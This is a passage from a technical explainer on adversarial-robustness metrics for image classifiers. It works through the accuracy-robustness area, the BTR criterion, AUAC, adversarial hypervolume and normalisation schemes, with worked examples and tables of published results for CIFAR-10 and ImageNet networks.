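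A weak model can also have a large S without any sampling error. A model whose accuracy is 0.11 at every RMSE up to 0.20 and 0.10 after that would have an S of 0.20. That is nearly three times the S of the more robust network of Woods and colleagues, although the model is almost always wrong. A constant classifier, whose accuracy is at most one percentage point lower, has an S of 0. The weak model's accuracy-robustness area would be small, because that measure also counts how far the accuracy curve lies above chance.

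S is also unaffected by changes higher up the curve. If the seven images in the example with distances between 0.01 and 0.04 all had distances of 0.05 instead, robust accuracy at size 0.04 would rise from 0.2 to 0.9, but S would still be 0.05. Of the two networks of Woods and colleagues, the one with the larger S had a clean accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 90.9% for the other. Someone who expects only small perturbations might reasonably prefer the network with the smaller S.

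### Measuring confidence instead of predictions

Some classes, such as "automobile" and "truck" in CIFAR-10, are so alike that even a good model can confuse them after a small change to the image. Woods and colleagues point out that a network may get better at telling both from birds and frogs, and become more confident of both, while the perturbation needed to make it mistake a car for a truck stays as small as before. An attack that stops at the first wrong answer will not measure this improvement.

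They therefore also use a criterion they call "better than random" (BTR). The attack continues until the softmax confidence in the true class drops below 1/V, where V is the number of classes. With ten classes, the attack on a photograph of a car continues until the network's confidence in "automobile" is under 10%, even if its confidence in "truck" became higher much earlier. Once the true class has less than 1/V, some other class must have more, so the prediction is wrong. For a correctly classified image, the BTR distance is therefore at least d. With two classes, the criteria are the same except for exact ties.

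The two criteria can give very different results when there are many classes. Woods and colleagues calculated the area between the curve and the chance line under both. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the area was 0.0004 with misclassification and 0.0013 with BTR. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was 0.0013 with misclassification and 0.0014 with BTR.

BTR has a weakness that misclassification does not share. Multiply all of a network's raw scores by the same positive number, and the highest score is still the highest for every possible input. No prediction changes, so neither do d and S. The confidences do change. Suppose that in a ten-class problem, a perturbed image has a raw score of 2 for its true class, 4 for one other class and 0 for the remaining eight:

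| Raw scores multiplied by | Confidence in the true class | Lost under BTR? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.0% | No |
| 1 | 10.6% | No |
| 2 | 1.8% | Yes |

The network gives the same wrong answer in all three rows. In general, the BTR condition is met when the average of e^(c(z_j − z_t)) over all classes j exceeds 1, where z_t is the true class's raw score and c is the multiplier. As c grows, the largest term dominates, and the condition approaches ordinary misclassification. As c shrinks towards 0, the condition approaches the requirement that the average score exceed the true class's score. Reducing c can lengthen BTR distances but never shorten them, so a developer could improve a network's BTR result by dividing its raw scores by a constant greater than 1, without making the network harder to fool. BTR distances are fair evidence of progress within one training method, but comparing methods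 requires some check that the confidences are on the same scale.

### Limits that apply to every classifier

S describes one model, but the data also limit how large it can be. Consider two images from different classes that are close enough for an attacker to turn both into the same third image. Whatever a classifier answers for that third image, it is wrong about one of the originals. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, build an exact limit from such pairs. For two equally common classes, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve at a given perturbation size is:

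lowest error = (1 − C) / 2

To find C, we pair each image of one class with an image of the other so that as many pairs as possible are confusable in this way. C is the share of pairs that are not confusable. With four images in each class and three confusable pairs, C is 1/4 and the lowest error is 3/8, which is one mistake per confusable pair among eight images. At a perturbation size where every pair is confusable, C is 0 and the lowest error is 1/2. No classifier can beat chance at that size, so no classifier's S can be larger.

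Bhagoji and colleagues compared this limit with the results of robustly trained networks. The gap widened as the permitted perturbation grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Most of the networks' errors at larger sizes were therefore avoidable given the data.

With more than two classes, a classifier may still beat chance even when an attacker can make any two images identical. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three inputs, each from a different class. If the inputs are equally common and an attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, a classifier can always rule out one class and choose at random between the other two. It is then right half the time, while chance accuracy is one third. If the attacker can make all three identical, no classifier can do better than one that always gives the same answer. Predictive power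 has then disappeared in the strictest sense, because the input no longer helps even the best possible classifier.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prove a limit of a different kind. Their inputs are strings of n bits, with every string equally likely, and perturbation size is the number of bits changed. If a classifier starts with an error rate of μ, which must be above 0 and at most 1/2, an attacker can raise it to at least 1/2 by changing no more than this many bits:

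√(n · ln(1/μ) / 2)

If a classifier is 99% accurate on n-bit inputs, changing 1.52√n bits per input is enough to make it wrong on half of all inputs. When n is large, 1.17√n is enough. For 10,000-bit inputs, that is about 117 bits, or 1.2% of each input.

The proof concerns how quickly a set of strings grows when every string within a few bit changes of it is added. The slowest-growing sets are balls, such as all strings with fewer than a certain number of ones. The number of ones in a random n-bit string averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The 1% of strings with the fewest ones are at least 2.33 standard deviations, or about 1.17√n ones, below the average. Half of all strings are therefore within about 1.17√n bit changes of this 1%. If the classifier's errors form any other set of the same size, at least as many inputs are within that distance of an error.

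The theorem holds for any classifier and any way of assigning the true classes, but it assumes that the input bits are uniformly distributed and that the classifier already makes some errors. Diochnos and colleagues note that results of this kind do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices. Their definition of error also differs from the one used in a robustness curve. They count an attack as successful if the classifier is wrong about the true class of the altered input, which may differ from that of the original.

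Suppose that 99% of the strings belong to one class and a classifier always predicts that class. On a robustness curve, which keeps the original labels, its accuracy is 99% at every perturbation size. Under the definition of Diochnos and colleagues, however, the attacker can raise its error to 50% by turning common strings into members of the rare class, which the classifier then gets wrong. The theorem bounds S for two equally common classes only if the perturbations leave the true class unchanged. They often cannot in this setting, because if each class makes up at least 1% of the strings, then for either class, half of all strings are within 1.52√n bit changes of a member.

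## The area between the robustness curve and chance

The accuracy-robustness area (ARA) is the area below the robustness curve and above the chance line, from size 0 to S:

ARA = ∫ from 0 to S of (R(ε) − N) dε

The area depends on how high the curve starts, how far it extends and its shape in between. The weak model whose accuracy stays at 0.11 up to an RMSE of 0.20 has a very large S, but its ARA is only 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002.

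### From an area to an average distance

The area can also be calculated directly from the minimal adversarial distances. In a test set of n images, an image with distance d raises the curve by 1/n at every perturbation size below d. It therefore adds a horizontal strip of height 1/n to the area under the curve. The area stops at S, so the strip's length is d or S, whichever is smaller. Adding up the strips gives the average of min(d, S). The part below the chance line is a rectangle of height N and width S, and subtracting it gives:

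ARA = E[min(d, S)] − N·S

Here E means the average over all inputs, including the initial mistakes.

In the ten-image example, S is 0.05, so the distance of 0.09 counts as 0.05 and the others stay as they are. The ten values add up to 0.26, so their average is 0.026. The rectangle's area is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the ARA is 0.026 − 0.005 = 0.021. The staircase gives the same result, because its five steps before S are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 above chance and each is 0.01 wide.

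The formula compares the model with a naive classifier, for which a share N of the distances are infinite and the rest are 0. If distances above S count as S, the naive classifier's average distance is N·S. The ARA is the model's average distance, computed with the same cap, minus N·S. It has the same unit as the distances, here RMSE.

Stopping at S gives the largest possible area, because the curve is above chance before S and never above it afterwards. A small mistake in S therefore has little effect on the area. For example, stopping at 0.04 instead of 0.05 lowers the ten-image ARA only from 0.021 to 0.020.

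The ARA is steadier than S when there are many classes. With 1,000 equally common classes and 1,000 test images, for example, S would rise by 0.1 if the two most resistant images each needed an extra 0.1 of RMSE to be misclassified, but the ARA would rise by only 0.0001.

### The triangle approximation

If the curve falls in a straight line from A to N, the area is a triangle with base S and height A − N:

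ARA ≈ ½ · S · (A − N)

For the ten images, this gives ½ × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.020, close to the exact 0.021.

The triangle formula uses only the two ends of the curve, so the true area can be anything from almost 0 to S·(A − N), which is twice the triangle's area. If the seven images with distances between 0.01 and 0.04 had distances of 0.05 instead, the curve would stay high until S, and the ARA would be 0.040. If they had distances of 0.001, the curve would drop to 0.2 and stay there until 0.05, and the ARA would be 0.0057. The formula gives 0.020 in both cases.

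A long, low tail of this kind is more likely when there are many classes, because the chance line is then close to zero and S falls among the distances of the most resistant images. Suppose a model classifies every unperturbed image correctly and its distances are log-normal with σ = 0.5. The triangle is then about 4% smaller than the true area with ten equally common classes, but more than twice the true area with 1,000. The formula is therefore a reasonable check on results for CIFAR-10, but a poor one for ImageNet.

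### How to measure it

Woods and colleagues measured the ARA as follows:

1. Draw images at random from the validation or test set and classify them unaltered, until the model has classified 1,000 correctly.
2. Attack each of those 1,000 images and record the RMSE of the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
3. Add a 0 to the list for every image that the model misclassified in step 1.
4. Use the list to calculate accuracy at each RMSE, and take the area above the naive baseline.

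If a model has a clean accuracy of 70%, the list has about 1,429 entries, of which 1,000 are above 0. Attacking an image takes much more computation than classifying it, so this procedure takes about as much computation for an inaccurate model as for an accurate one of the same size.

Step 3 matters because the attack skips images that the classifier already misclassifies. In the ten-image example, leaving out the one misclassified image would raise S from 0.05 to 0.09 and the ARA from 0.021 to 0.024.

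The attack in step 2 is a minimum-norm attack that takes 450 steps, starting from the unaltered image. What happens at each step depends on the network's current answer:

- If the answer is still right, the program changes the image in the direction that lowers the softmax confidence in the true class fastest. It scales the gradient to a fixed length, so a shallow gradient gives as strong a push as a steep one.
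- If the answer is wrong, the program saves the perturbation if it is the shortest successful one so far, and then shrinks it.

The image moves back and forth across the decision boundary as the program searches for a closer crossing point. Each step also carries over some of the movement from earlier steps, a common technique called momentum.

Woods and colleagues found that alternating between the two aims balanced them better than combining them in a weighted sum, as Carlini and Wagner do, and produced smaller perturbations. An ARA measured this way is still an upper bound, as is the curve it comes from.

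### Published values

The paper's main comparison is between two CIFAR-10 networks. One is a ResNet-50 that Mądry and colleagues trained against L2 attacks with an RMSE of 0.009. The other is a smaller ResNet-44 that Woods and colleagues trained with adversarial training and a penalty on how quickly the network's raw scores change when the input changes.

| | Mądry and colleagues | Woods and colleagues |
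|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.9% | 68.4% |
| S | about 0.03 | about 0.07 |
| ARA | 0.0124 | 0.0197 |
| Triangle formula | 0.0121 | 0.0204 |

The formula comes within 4% of the ARA for both networks. Some of this agreement is luck, because the values of S are rounded. If "about 0.03" means between 0.025 and 0.035, the triangle's area for the first network could be between 0.010 and 0.014. The figures are still consistent with curves that fall fairly steadily.

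The second network is more robust by this score, even though its clean accuracy is 22.5 percentage points lower and it is more accurate than the first only when the perturbation's RMSE exceeds about 0.013.

The paper also gives values for other networks:

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard ResNet-44 | 92.2% | 0.0013 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues | not given | 0.0065 |
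| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-44 trained by Mądry's method | 87.4% | 0.0107 |
| ImageNet | Standard ResNet-18 | 65.6% | 0.0004 |
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues, ResNet-50 | not given | 0.0022 |
| ImageNet | Woods and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 42.2% | 0.0053 |

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the triangle formula implies an S of about 0.003. This is less than 1/255, the smallest change in a colour value that an 8-bit image file can record.

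These values come from different kinds of test. Woods and colleagues ran their own attack on the networks they trained. They got the curve for Mądry's ResNet-50 from Mądry through personal communication, and had to extrapolate it to calculate the area. They therefore also trained a ResNet-44 by his method and attacked it themselves. This network's ARA is 0.0107 in the table of results but 0.0104 elsewhere in the paper. The size of the improvement depends on the comparison network, since 0.0197 is 84% more than 0.0107 but only 59% more than 0.0124.

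The figures for Cohen and colleagues come from their own published results. Their method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. It can certify, with high confidence, that no perturbation up to some size will change that answer. A certified curve is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas a curve from an attack is an upper bound. Cohen and colleagues mainly report certified curves, and if the areas came from those, the method of measurement may explain part of the gap. However, their ImageNet network was larger, and Woods and colleagues point out that larger networks tend to be more robust.

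Small differences between ARA values may also be noise. Woods and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in a setting with almost no effect, and the networks' ARAs ranged from 0.0082 to 0.0084. Results from small test sets are less certain. For a network that detects nodules in chest X-rays, adding training images checked by a person raised the ARA from 0.00057 to 0.00095. The test set had only 48 images, and according to the paper, noise may have inflated the gain.

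The choice of baseline can matter even more. On the objects cut out of COCO, the high chance accuracy of 31.4% removes much of the area. The standard network had a clean accuracy of 77.3% and an ARA of 0.0003, and the best ARA with ordinary training was 0.0029. Two other networks, trained with every class weighted equally, had ARAs of 0.0054 and 0.0055. But their accuracies were 26.9% and 25.8%, so their areas would have been 0 against a baseline of 31.4%. The paper says it used a lower baseline for the confidence-based (BTR) areas of these two networks, and it must have done the same here, so their ARAs can't be compared with 0.0029.

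### The case for the score

Woods and colleagues give two main reasons for using the ARA. It accounts for adversarial examples of every size, so nobody has to choose a maximum size, and it combines a classifier's predictive power with its ability to withstand an attacker.

The area between the robustness curve and chance (ARA) can reveal differences that clean accuracy does not. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks were a standard network, one with a weak version of the penalty, and one with a stronger version. Their clean accuracies were 92.2%, 92.5% and 92.4%, but their ARAs were 0.0013, 0.0022 and 0.0039. By this score, the third network was three times as robust as the first, without losing clean accuracy.

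According to the paper, if two networks have equal clean accuracy and one has three times the ARA of the other, it keeps its predictive power against three times as much noise. This is true only if the two curves have the same shape. In the ten-image example, moving the seven images to 0.05 almost doubles the ARA but leaves S unchanged.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* objects that the ARA counts accuracy that is above chance but too low to be useful. Its score, expected viable performance, is the whole area under the curve up to the point where accuracy falls below a required minimum. With the default minimum of 25% for ten classes, the ten-image model scores 0.024. The paper applied the score to CIFAR-10 networks with a minimum of 70%. A network trained against L2 perturbations of 0.5 scored higher than networks trained against larger ones, whose gains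 came mostly at accuracies below 70%. According to the paper, training against the larger perturbations would have raised the ARA.

The same paper notes that subtracting chance gives relatively more weight to accuracy under small perturbations, because the subtracted rectangle, N·S, is larger for models with a larger S. For the two main CIFAR-10 networks, the rectangles are about 0.003 and 0.007. The second network's area is 59% larger than the first's with the subtraction, and would be 73% larger without it.

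Subtracting chance accuracy is still useful, because without it a classifier that ignores its input would have an infinite area under its robustness curve unless someone set a maximum perturbation size.

### The area up to a chosen maximum

*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* does set a maximum. Its score, the area under the accuracy curve (AUAC), is the average robust accuracy between size 0 and that maximum:

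AUAC = (1/ε_max) · ∫ from 0 to ε_max of R(ε) dε

AUAC lies between 0 and 1, so it can be read as a percentage. For the ten images, it is 52% with a maximum perturbation size of 0.05 and 30% with a maximum of 0.10. If the maximum equals S, then ARA = S·(AUAC − N), which for the ten images is 0.05 × (0.52 − 0.1) = 0.021.

The maximum perturbation size excludes perturbations too large to be of interest. The paper used two L-infinity maxima for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It chose 16/255 because larger perturbations become visible, and 30/255 because beyond that a person would no longer recognise the class. Both limits are judgements about what people can see, and the choice between them can change which model ranks as most robust.

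The paper compared small CIFAR-10 networks that differed in σ, a setting of its training method:

| σ | AUAC up to 16/255 | AUAC up to 30/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.44% | 25.32% |
| 0.1 | 39.94% | 28.16% |
| 1 | 44.26% | 29.69% |
| 10 | 44.69% | 28.09% |
| 100 | 44.38% | 27.11% |

With the smaller maximum, σ = 10 ranks first, σ = 1 third and σ = 0.1 fourth. With the larger maximum, σ = 1 ranks first, σ = 0.1 second and σ = 10 third. The top values in the first column differ by less than half a percentage point, so the lead of σ = 10 may not mean much, but its fall shows how much the ranking depends on the range.

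The AUAC does not subtract chance, so a classifier that always predicts the same CIFAR-10 class would score 10% with either maximum. An ordinarily trained network of the same type scored less than that, 5.79% with the smaller maximum and 3.09% with the larger.

*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026), which studies classifiers that see each training example only once, uses a different range: the area between L-infinity sizes of 0.05 and 0.35. Starting at 0.05 leaves out clean accuracy and the smallest perturbations. The main results also include only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so its initial mistakes don't count against it.

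Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, use perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.3 and call this range an experimental choice. They also divide the area by clean accuracy. This addresses a later objection, in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), that the raw area is unfair to models with different starting accuracies.

The area can also be measured until accuracy reaches zero, as Scionis and colleagues do when comparing attacks. This requires no chosen maximum, but the result is the average of d, so very resistant images can raise it a lot. For the ten images, the average is 0.030. If the largest distance were 0.30 instead of 0.09, the average would rise to 0.051, but the ARA would stay at 0.021.

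Scionis and colleagues rank models by a different area, the one between a model's robustness curve and the highest robust accuracy that any model in the group achieves at each perturbation size, measured over the whole range of sizes. This score, the Defense Optimality Index, requires no single reference size, but it depends on which other models are in the group.

### Adversarial hypervolume

A robustness curve counts a correct answer in full, whether the model is almost certain of it or barely prefers it to another class. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, propose a score that takes the difference into account. For a given image, the margin is the model's confidence in the true class minus its highest confidence in any other class. At each perturbation size, an attack makes the margin as small as it can, and any negative margin counts as 0. The adversarial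 hypervolume is the area under the resulting curve up to a chosen maximum size, averaged over the test images. ("Hypervolume" is a term from optimisation with several goals, here a small perturbation and a low margin.)

Guo and colleagues divide the range of perturbation sizes into ten equal intervals and run a version of projected gradient descent at the largest size in each. They rescale the sizes so that the whole range has a width of 1, multiply each margin by the width of its interval, and add up the ten products. The true margin never rises as the permitted size grows, so measuring it at the end of each interval makes the sum slightly too small. The error is inversely proportional to the number of intervals, and they found it negligible with more than ten.

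If every positive margin counted as 1, the result would be the average robust accuracy over the range, which is the AUAC. Real margins are at most 1, so the hypervolume can't be larger than the AUAC for the same attacks.

The extra information can separate models that have similar accuracy at a single perturbation size. Guo and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an L2 perturbation limit of 0.5. Their own network had a robust accuracy of 76.28% and a hypervolume of 0.725, while the other had 76.34% and 0.589. Their network was therefore more confident on average in its correct answers, kept more of its accuracy at smaller perturbation sizes, or both.

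Greater confidence does not always mean greater robustness. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues removed the computer-generated images from their training data, and robust accuracy at an L-infinity perturbation size of 8/255 fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, but the hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They suggest that the network had become overconfident, and conclude that an evaluation needs both robust accuracy and hypervolume.

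The hypervolume again requires choosing a maximum perturbation size and, like the BTR criterion, depends on the scale of the raw scores. Suppose a perturbed image has a raw score of 2 for its true class, 1 for one other class and 0 for the remaining eight. The margin is 0.26, and doubling all the raw scores raises it to 0.67. As the scaling factor grows, every positive margin approaches 1 and the hypervolume approaches the average robust accuracy. Rescaling would not change the ARA or AUAC, provided the attacks still found the smallest perturbations.

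## When an area score favours an accurate but fragile model

A model can have a large accuracy-robustness area (ARA) because it is very accurate under small perturbations, even if a moderate perturbation reduces its accuracy to chance. Someone who uses the ARA to find the most robust model may therefore choose one that is easier to break than another candidate.

### The argument

The objection has three premises:

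1. Of two models, the one whose accuracy falls to chance at the smaller perturbation size, S, is the more fragile.
2. For a roughly triangular curve, the ARA is ½ · S · (A − N), so higher clean accuracy, A, can make up for a smaller S.
3. Some pairs of models differ enough in A, and little enough in S, for the more fragile one to have the larger area.

It follows that the ARA sometimes ranks the more fragile model as the more robust. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so that chance accuracy, N, is 0.1, and both curves are straight lines:

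| | Accurate model | Resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| S | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| ARA | 0.0085 | 0.0080 |

The accurate model's ARA is about 6% larger than the resistant model's, even though a perturbation half as large brings it down to chance. The two curves cross at a perturbation size of about 0.014. The accurate model is ahead below that size and the resistant model above it, but the area between the curves is larger below the crossing (0.0031) than above it (0.0026).

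Under the formula, raising clean accuracy by one percentage point increases the accurate model's area as much as raising S by 1.2%. For the resistant model, which is closer to chance, the same gain in accuracy is equivalent to raising S by 2.5%.

The first premise is open to dispute. Woods and colleagues call a model "more fragile" if it has high clean accuracy and a low ARA. By that definition, the more fragile of two accurate models cannot have the higher ARA. The objection works only if fragility means a small S, and S does not reflect how accuracy changes before it reaches chance.

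Whether the accurate model's higher score is justified depends on the attacks one expects. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* treats robustness as average performance over the perturbation sizes a model might be attacked with, weighted by how likely each size is. If all sizes from 0 to 0.04 are equally likely, and accuracy below chance counts as chance, the accurate model averages 0.2125 above chance and the resistant one 0.20. The ARA ranks them the same way. But if every attacker uses a size of 0.03, the accurate model does no better than always giving the same answer, while the resistant model is still right 20% of the time.

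### How far accuracy can make up for a small S

Call the more accurate model 1 and the other model 2. With triangular curves, model 1 has the larger ARA only if:

S₂ / S₁ < (A₁ − N) / (A₂ − N)

In the example, S₂/S₁ is 2 and the right-hand side is 0.85/0.40, or 2.125, so the accurate model has a slightly larger area. The resistant model would have the larger area if its S were 0.043 instead of 0.04.

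Clean accuracy cannot exceed 1, which limits the effect. Against a model with a clean accuracy of 68.4%, even a perfectly accurate model wins only if S₂/S₁ is below 0.9/0.584, or 1.54. Its S must therefore be at least 65% of the other model's. The limit is looser when the less accurate model is closer to chance:

| Clean accuracy of model 2 | Highest possible limit on S₂/S₁ |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.13 |
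| 80% | 1.29 |
| 68.4% | 1.54 |
| 50% | 2.25 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 9 |

These figures are for ten equally common classes. With two classes, chance accuracy is 50%, and the limit against a model with 68.4% accuracy rises to 2.7.

Other curve shapes remove the limit. The ARA can always be written as k · S · (A − N), where k is ½ for a triangle, close to 1 for a curve that stays high until just before S, and close to 0 for one that drops at once and leaves a long, low tail. The condition then becomes:

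S₂ / S₁ < (k₁ / k₂) · (A₁ − N) / (A₂ − N)

Since k₂ can be arbitrarily close to 0, the right-hand side can be arbitrarily large. Suppose two models both have a clean accuracy of 0.9. The first keeps that accuracy up to a perturbation size of 0.02 and then falls to chance, so its ARA is 0.016. The second falls to 0.15 under the slightest perturbation and stays there until 0.20, so its ARA is about 0.010. The first model has the higher ARA, although its S is a tenth of the second's.

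This example is a weaker argument against the ARA than it seems. Both models have a clean accuracy of 0.9, so clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference in their scores. The first model scores higher because it is right six times as often under small perturbations, and few people would call the second model robust just because it stays slightly better than chance up to larger perturbations.

### What happened with real networks

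The ARA handles an accurate but fragile model well in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The classifier that averages many weak features is more than 99% accurate, but an attacker can reduce it to chance by shifting every feature by the strength of the weak signal, which cancels that signal. If the signal's strength is 0.1, S is 0.1, and with two classes the ARA is at most 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate at every size below 1, so its ARA is 0.45. The tenfold difference in S far outweighs the first classifier's extra accuracy.

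Woods and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their 68.4% CIFAR-10 network with a ResNet-44 they had trained by Mądry's method. The ResNet-44 had a clean accuracy of 87.4%, but its S was only 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the 68.4% network. The 68.4% network became more accurate than the ResNet-44 at an RMSE of about 0.01, a change they describe as virtually imperceptible. Even perfect clean accuracy, with S unchanged, would have raised the ResNet-44's ARA only from 0.0107 to about 0.0135, still well below the 68.4% network's 0.0197.

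Their tables also contain pairs in which the more accurate network has the higher ARA. The tables do not give S for most networks, but by the triangle formula it is roughly twice the ARA divided by A − N. The next table uses this estimate to compare four pairs. "Height ratio" is the more accurate network's A − N divided by the other's, and "S ratio" is the less accurate network's S divided by the other's.

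| Dataset | More accurate (clean accuracy, ARA) | Less accurate (clean accuracy, ARA) | Height ratio | S ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.4%, 0.0107 | 68.4%, 0.0197 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5%, 0.0083 | 56.5%, 0.0110 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0%, 0.0125 | 56.5%, 0.0110 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | 45.5%, 0.0041 | 23.7%, 0.0038 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

In the last two rows, the network with the smaller S has the larger ARA, as the objection predicts. But the third row may not be a fair example. Its two networks differ only in their activation function, the rule each unit applies to its input. The less accurate network used the ordinary version, which has a sharp corner, and the other used a smoothed version. Woods and colleagues suspected that the corner made the gradients harder for their attack to follow. If so, the attack may have overestimated the less accurate network's S.

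The ImageNet pair belongs to a series of three networks, trained with an increasingly strong penalty on rapid changes in the raw scores:

| Clean accuracy | ARA | S from the triangle formula | BTR area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.5% | 0.0041 | 0.018 | 0.0182 |
| 35.5% | 0.0041 | 0.023 | 0.0243 |
| 23.7% | 0.0038 | 0.032 | 0.0388 |

As the penalty grew, the networks lost almost half their accuracy, and S apparently rose by about 80%. These effects nearly cancelled, so the ARA hardly changed. The BTR area, which uses confidence in the true class instead of the prediction, more than doubled. Woods and colleagues write that on ImageNet the ARA "did not scale well as accuracy fell", while the BTR area did.

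Neither column establishes which network is the most robust. The triangle formula is unreliable with 1,000 classes, so the values of S are rough. The training method also pushed the raw scores towards 0, which can lengthen BTR distances without making a network harder to fool.

### Accuracy gaps between ordinary and robust models

The objection matters more when models differ greatly in clean accuracy. Bunzel collected the clean accuracies of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench and compared them with the best ordinary models. The height ratios in the last column follow from his figures:

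| Dataset and training limit | Average robust model | Best ordinary model | Height ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.5% | 99.5% | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 99.5% | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.6% | 96.1% | 1.45 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 73.1% | 91.0% | 1.24 |

With triangular curves, the best ordinary model could beat the average robust one on CIFAR-100 only if its S were at least 69% of the robust model's. On the other three tests, it would need at least 80%. Ordinary networks fall far short of this. In Woods and colleagues' results, the triangle formula gives the standard CIFAR-10 network an S about one twentieth of their best network's.

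Ordinary networks also get a lower ARA when chance accuracy is high. On the objects cut out of COCO, where chance is 31.4%, the standard network's clean accuracy was 77.3% and the penalised network's was 45.2%, so the standard network's margin above chance was 3.3 times as large. The penalised network still had almost ten times the ARA, because its S, estimated with the triangle formula, was roughly 30 times as large.

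On CIFAR-10, the least accurate robust model in Bunzel's collection scored 54.8 percentage points below the best ordinary one. Its clean accuracy was therefore about 44.7%, which gives a height ratio of 2.6. An ordinary model would still need an S at least 39% as large as the robust model's to have the larger area.

Accuracy is more likely to determine which model scores higher when both are robust, because their values of S may be close. RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 model for L-infinity attacks has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, while the robust models published in 2020 averaged 84.6%. The ratio of these accuracies, measured above chance, is 1.12, so with triangular curves the more accurate model has the higher area score unless the other's S is more than 12% larger. Differences of that size are common enough that one should check S before calling either model more robust.

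High accuracy and high robustness often go together on the leaderboard. On all four tests, the ten models with the highest robust accuracy were 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the average robust model. This is partly because a model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy. The ARA and a score without this bias would therefore probably agree about many of the leading models.

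### Dividing by clean accuracy

An obvious remedy is to divide by clean accuracy, so that every curve starts at 1. Kunhardt and colleagues do this with the area over a chosen range of perturbation sizes, from ε₀ to ε₁:

R = (area under the curve from ε₀ to ε₁) / (accuracy at ε₀ × (ε₁ − ε₀))

Dividing the area score by a network's initial accuracy is meant to make networks trained on handwritten digits comparable with networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the same training settings, a ResNet-50 reached about 99% accuracy on the digits but only about 80% on CIFAR-10. Without the division, the digit network might seem more robust simply because its accuracy started higher.

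Dividing average accuracy by clean accuracy corrects the ranking of the accurate and resistant models above. Between perturbation sizes 0 and 0.02, the accurate model's average accuracy is 0.525 and the resistant model's is 0.40. After the division, their scores are 0.55 and 0.80, so the resistant model now ranks first.

But a classifier that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score of 1, because its accuracy never changes. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) warns about this problem in a simpler score, accuracy on perturbed images divided by clean accuracy. An untrained model giving random answers would seem completely robust by that score, so the paper compares only models with similar clean accuracies. This is sensible, but it rules out comparing models whose clean accuracies differ widely, which is when someone would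 want a correction.

Differences in chance accuracy also complicate the division. Kunhardt and colleagues note that their score would mislead if one dataset had two classes and the other ten, because a model reduced to guessing would keep 50% accuracy on the first and 10% on the second. They suggest such a comparison would need a measure from signal detection theory that separates real discrimination from guessing.

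One could instead subtract chance from clean accuracy and divide the ARA by the result, A − N. The score is then undefined for a constant classifier, because the ARA and A − N are both 0. But for a triangular curve the score is just S/2, which doesn't include clean accuracy. A model whose accuracy is 0.11 up to an RMSE of 0.20 would score 0.20, about six times as much as the best CIFAR-10 network of Woods and colleagues.

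Some scores described as normalised do not work this way. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that control simulated robots from camera images, using a learned model of how their surroundings behave. It calculates a "clean-normalized" area by dividing by a constant for each benchmark, which is 1,000 for the one scored by points and 1 for the one scored by success rate. On the first benchmark, the Dreamer agent averaged 943 points without an attack and Dreamer-Pro averaged 859. If both lost the same fraction of their points at every perturbation size, Dreamer's area would still be about 10% larger. The constant puts the two benchmarks on a common scale but does not remove the advantage of a high starting score.

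*Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2023) instead plots existing methods by their clean accuracy and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, fits a curve through the points, and scores a new method by its distance above or below the curve. The idea comes from video compression, where engineers compare codecs by how well they balance file size and picture quality. An accurate but fragile model and an inaccurate but resistant one can both lie on the curve and score 0. The score is therefore useful for judging whether a training method improves on the usual trade-off, but it cannot show which of those two models is more robust, and it depends on the methods used to fit the curve.

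### Requiring a minimum accuracy

Expected viable performance (EVP), the area under the curve down to a required minimum accuracy, is another possible remedy. If that minimum is above chance, a constant classifier scores 0, so EVP avoids the main problem with dividing by clean accuracy.

It does not stop accuracy from making up for fragility, however. If the accurate and resistant models' curves continue to fall after reaching chance, their scores are as follows:

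| Minimum accuracy | Accurate model | Resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0105 | 0.0120 |
| 25% | 0.0099 | 0.0094 |
| 40% | 0.0087 | 0.0045 |
| 60% | 0.0064 | 0 |

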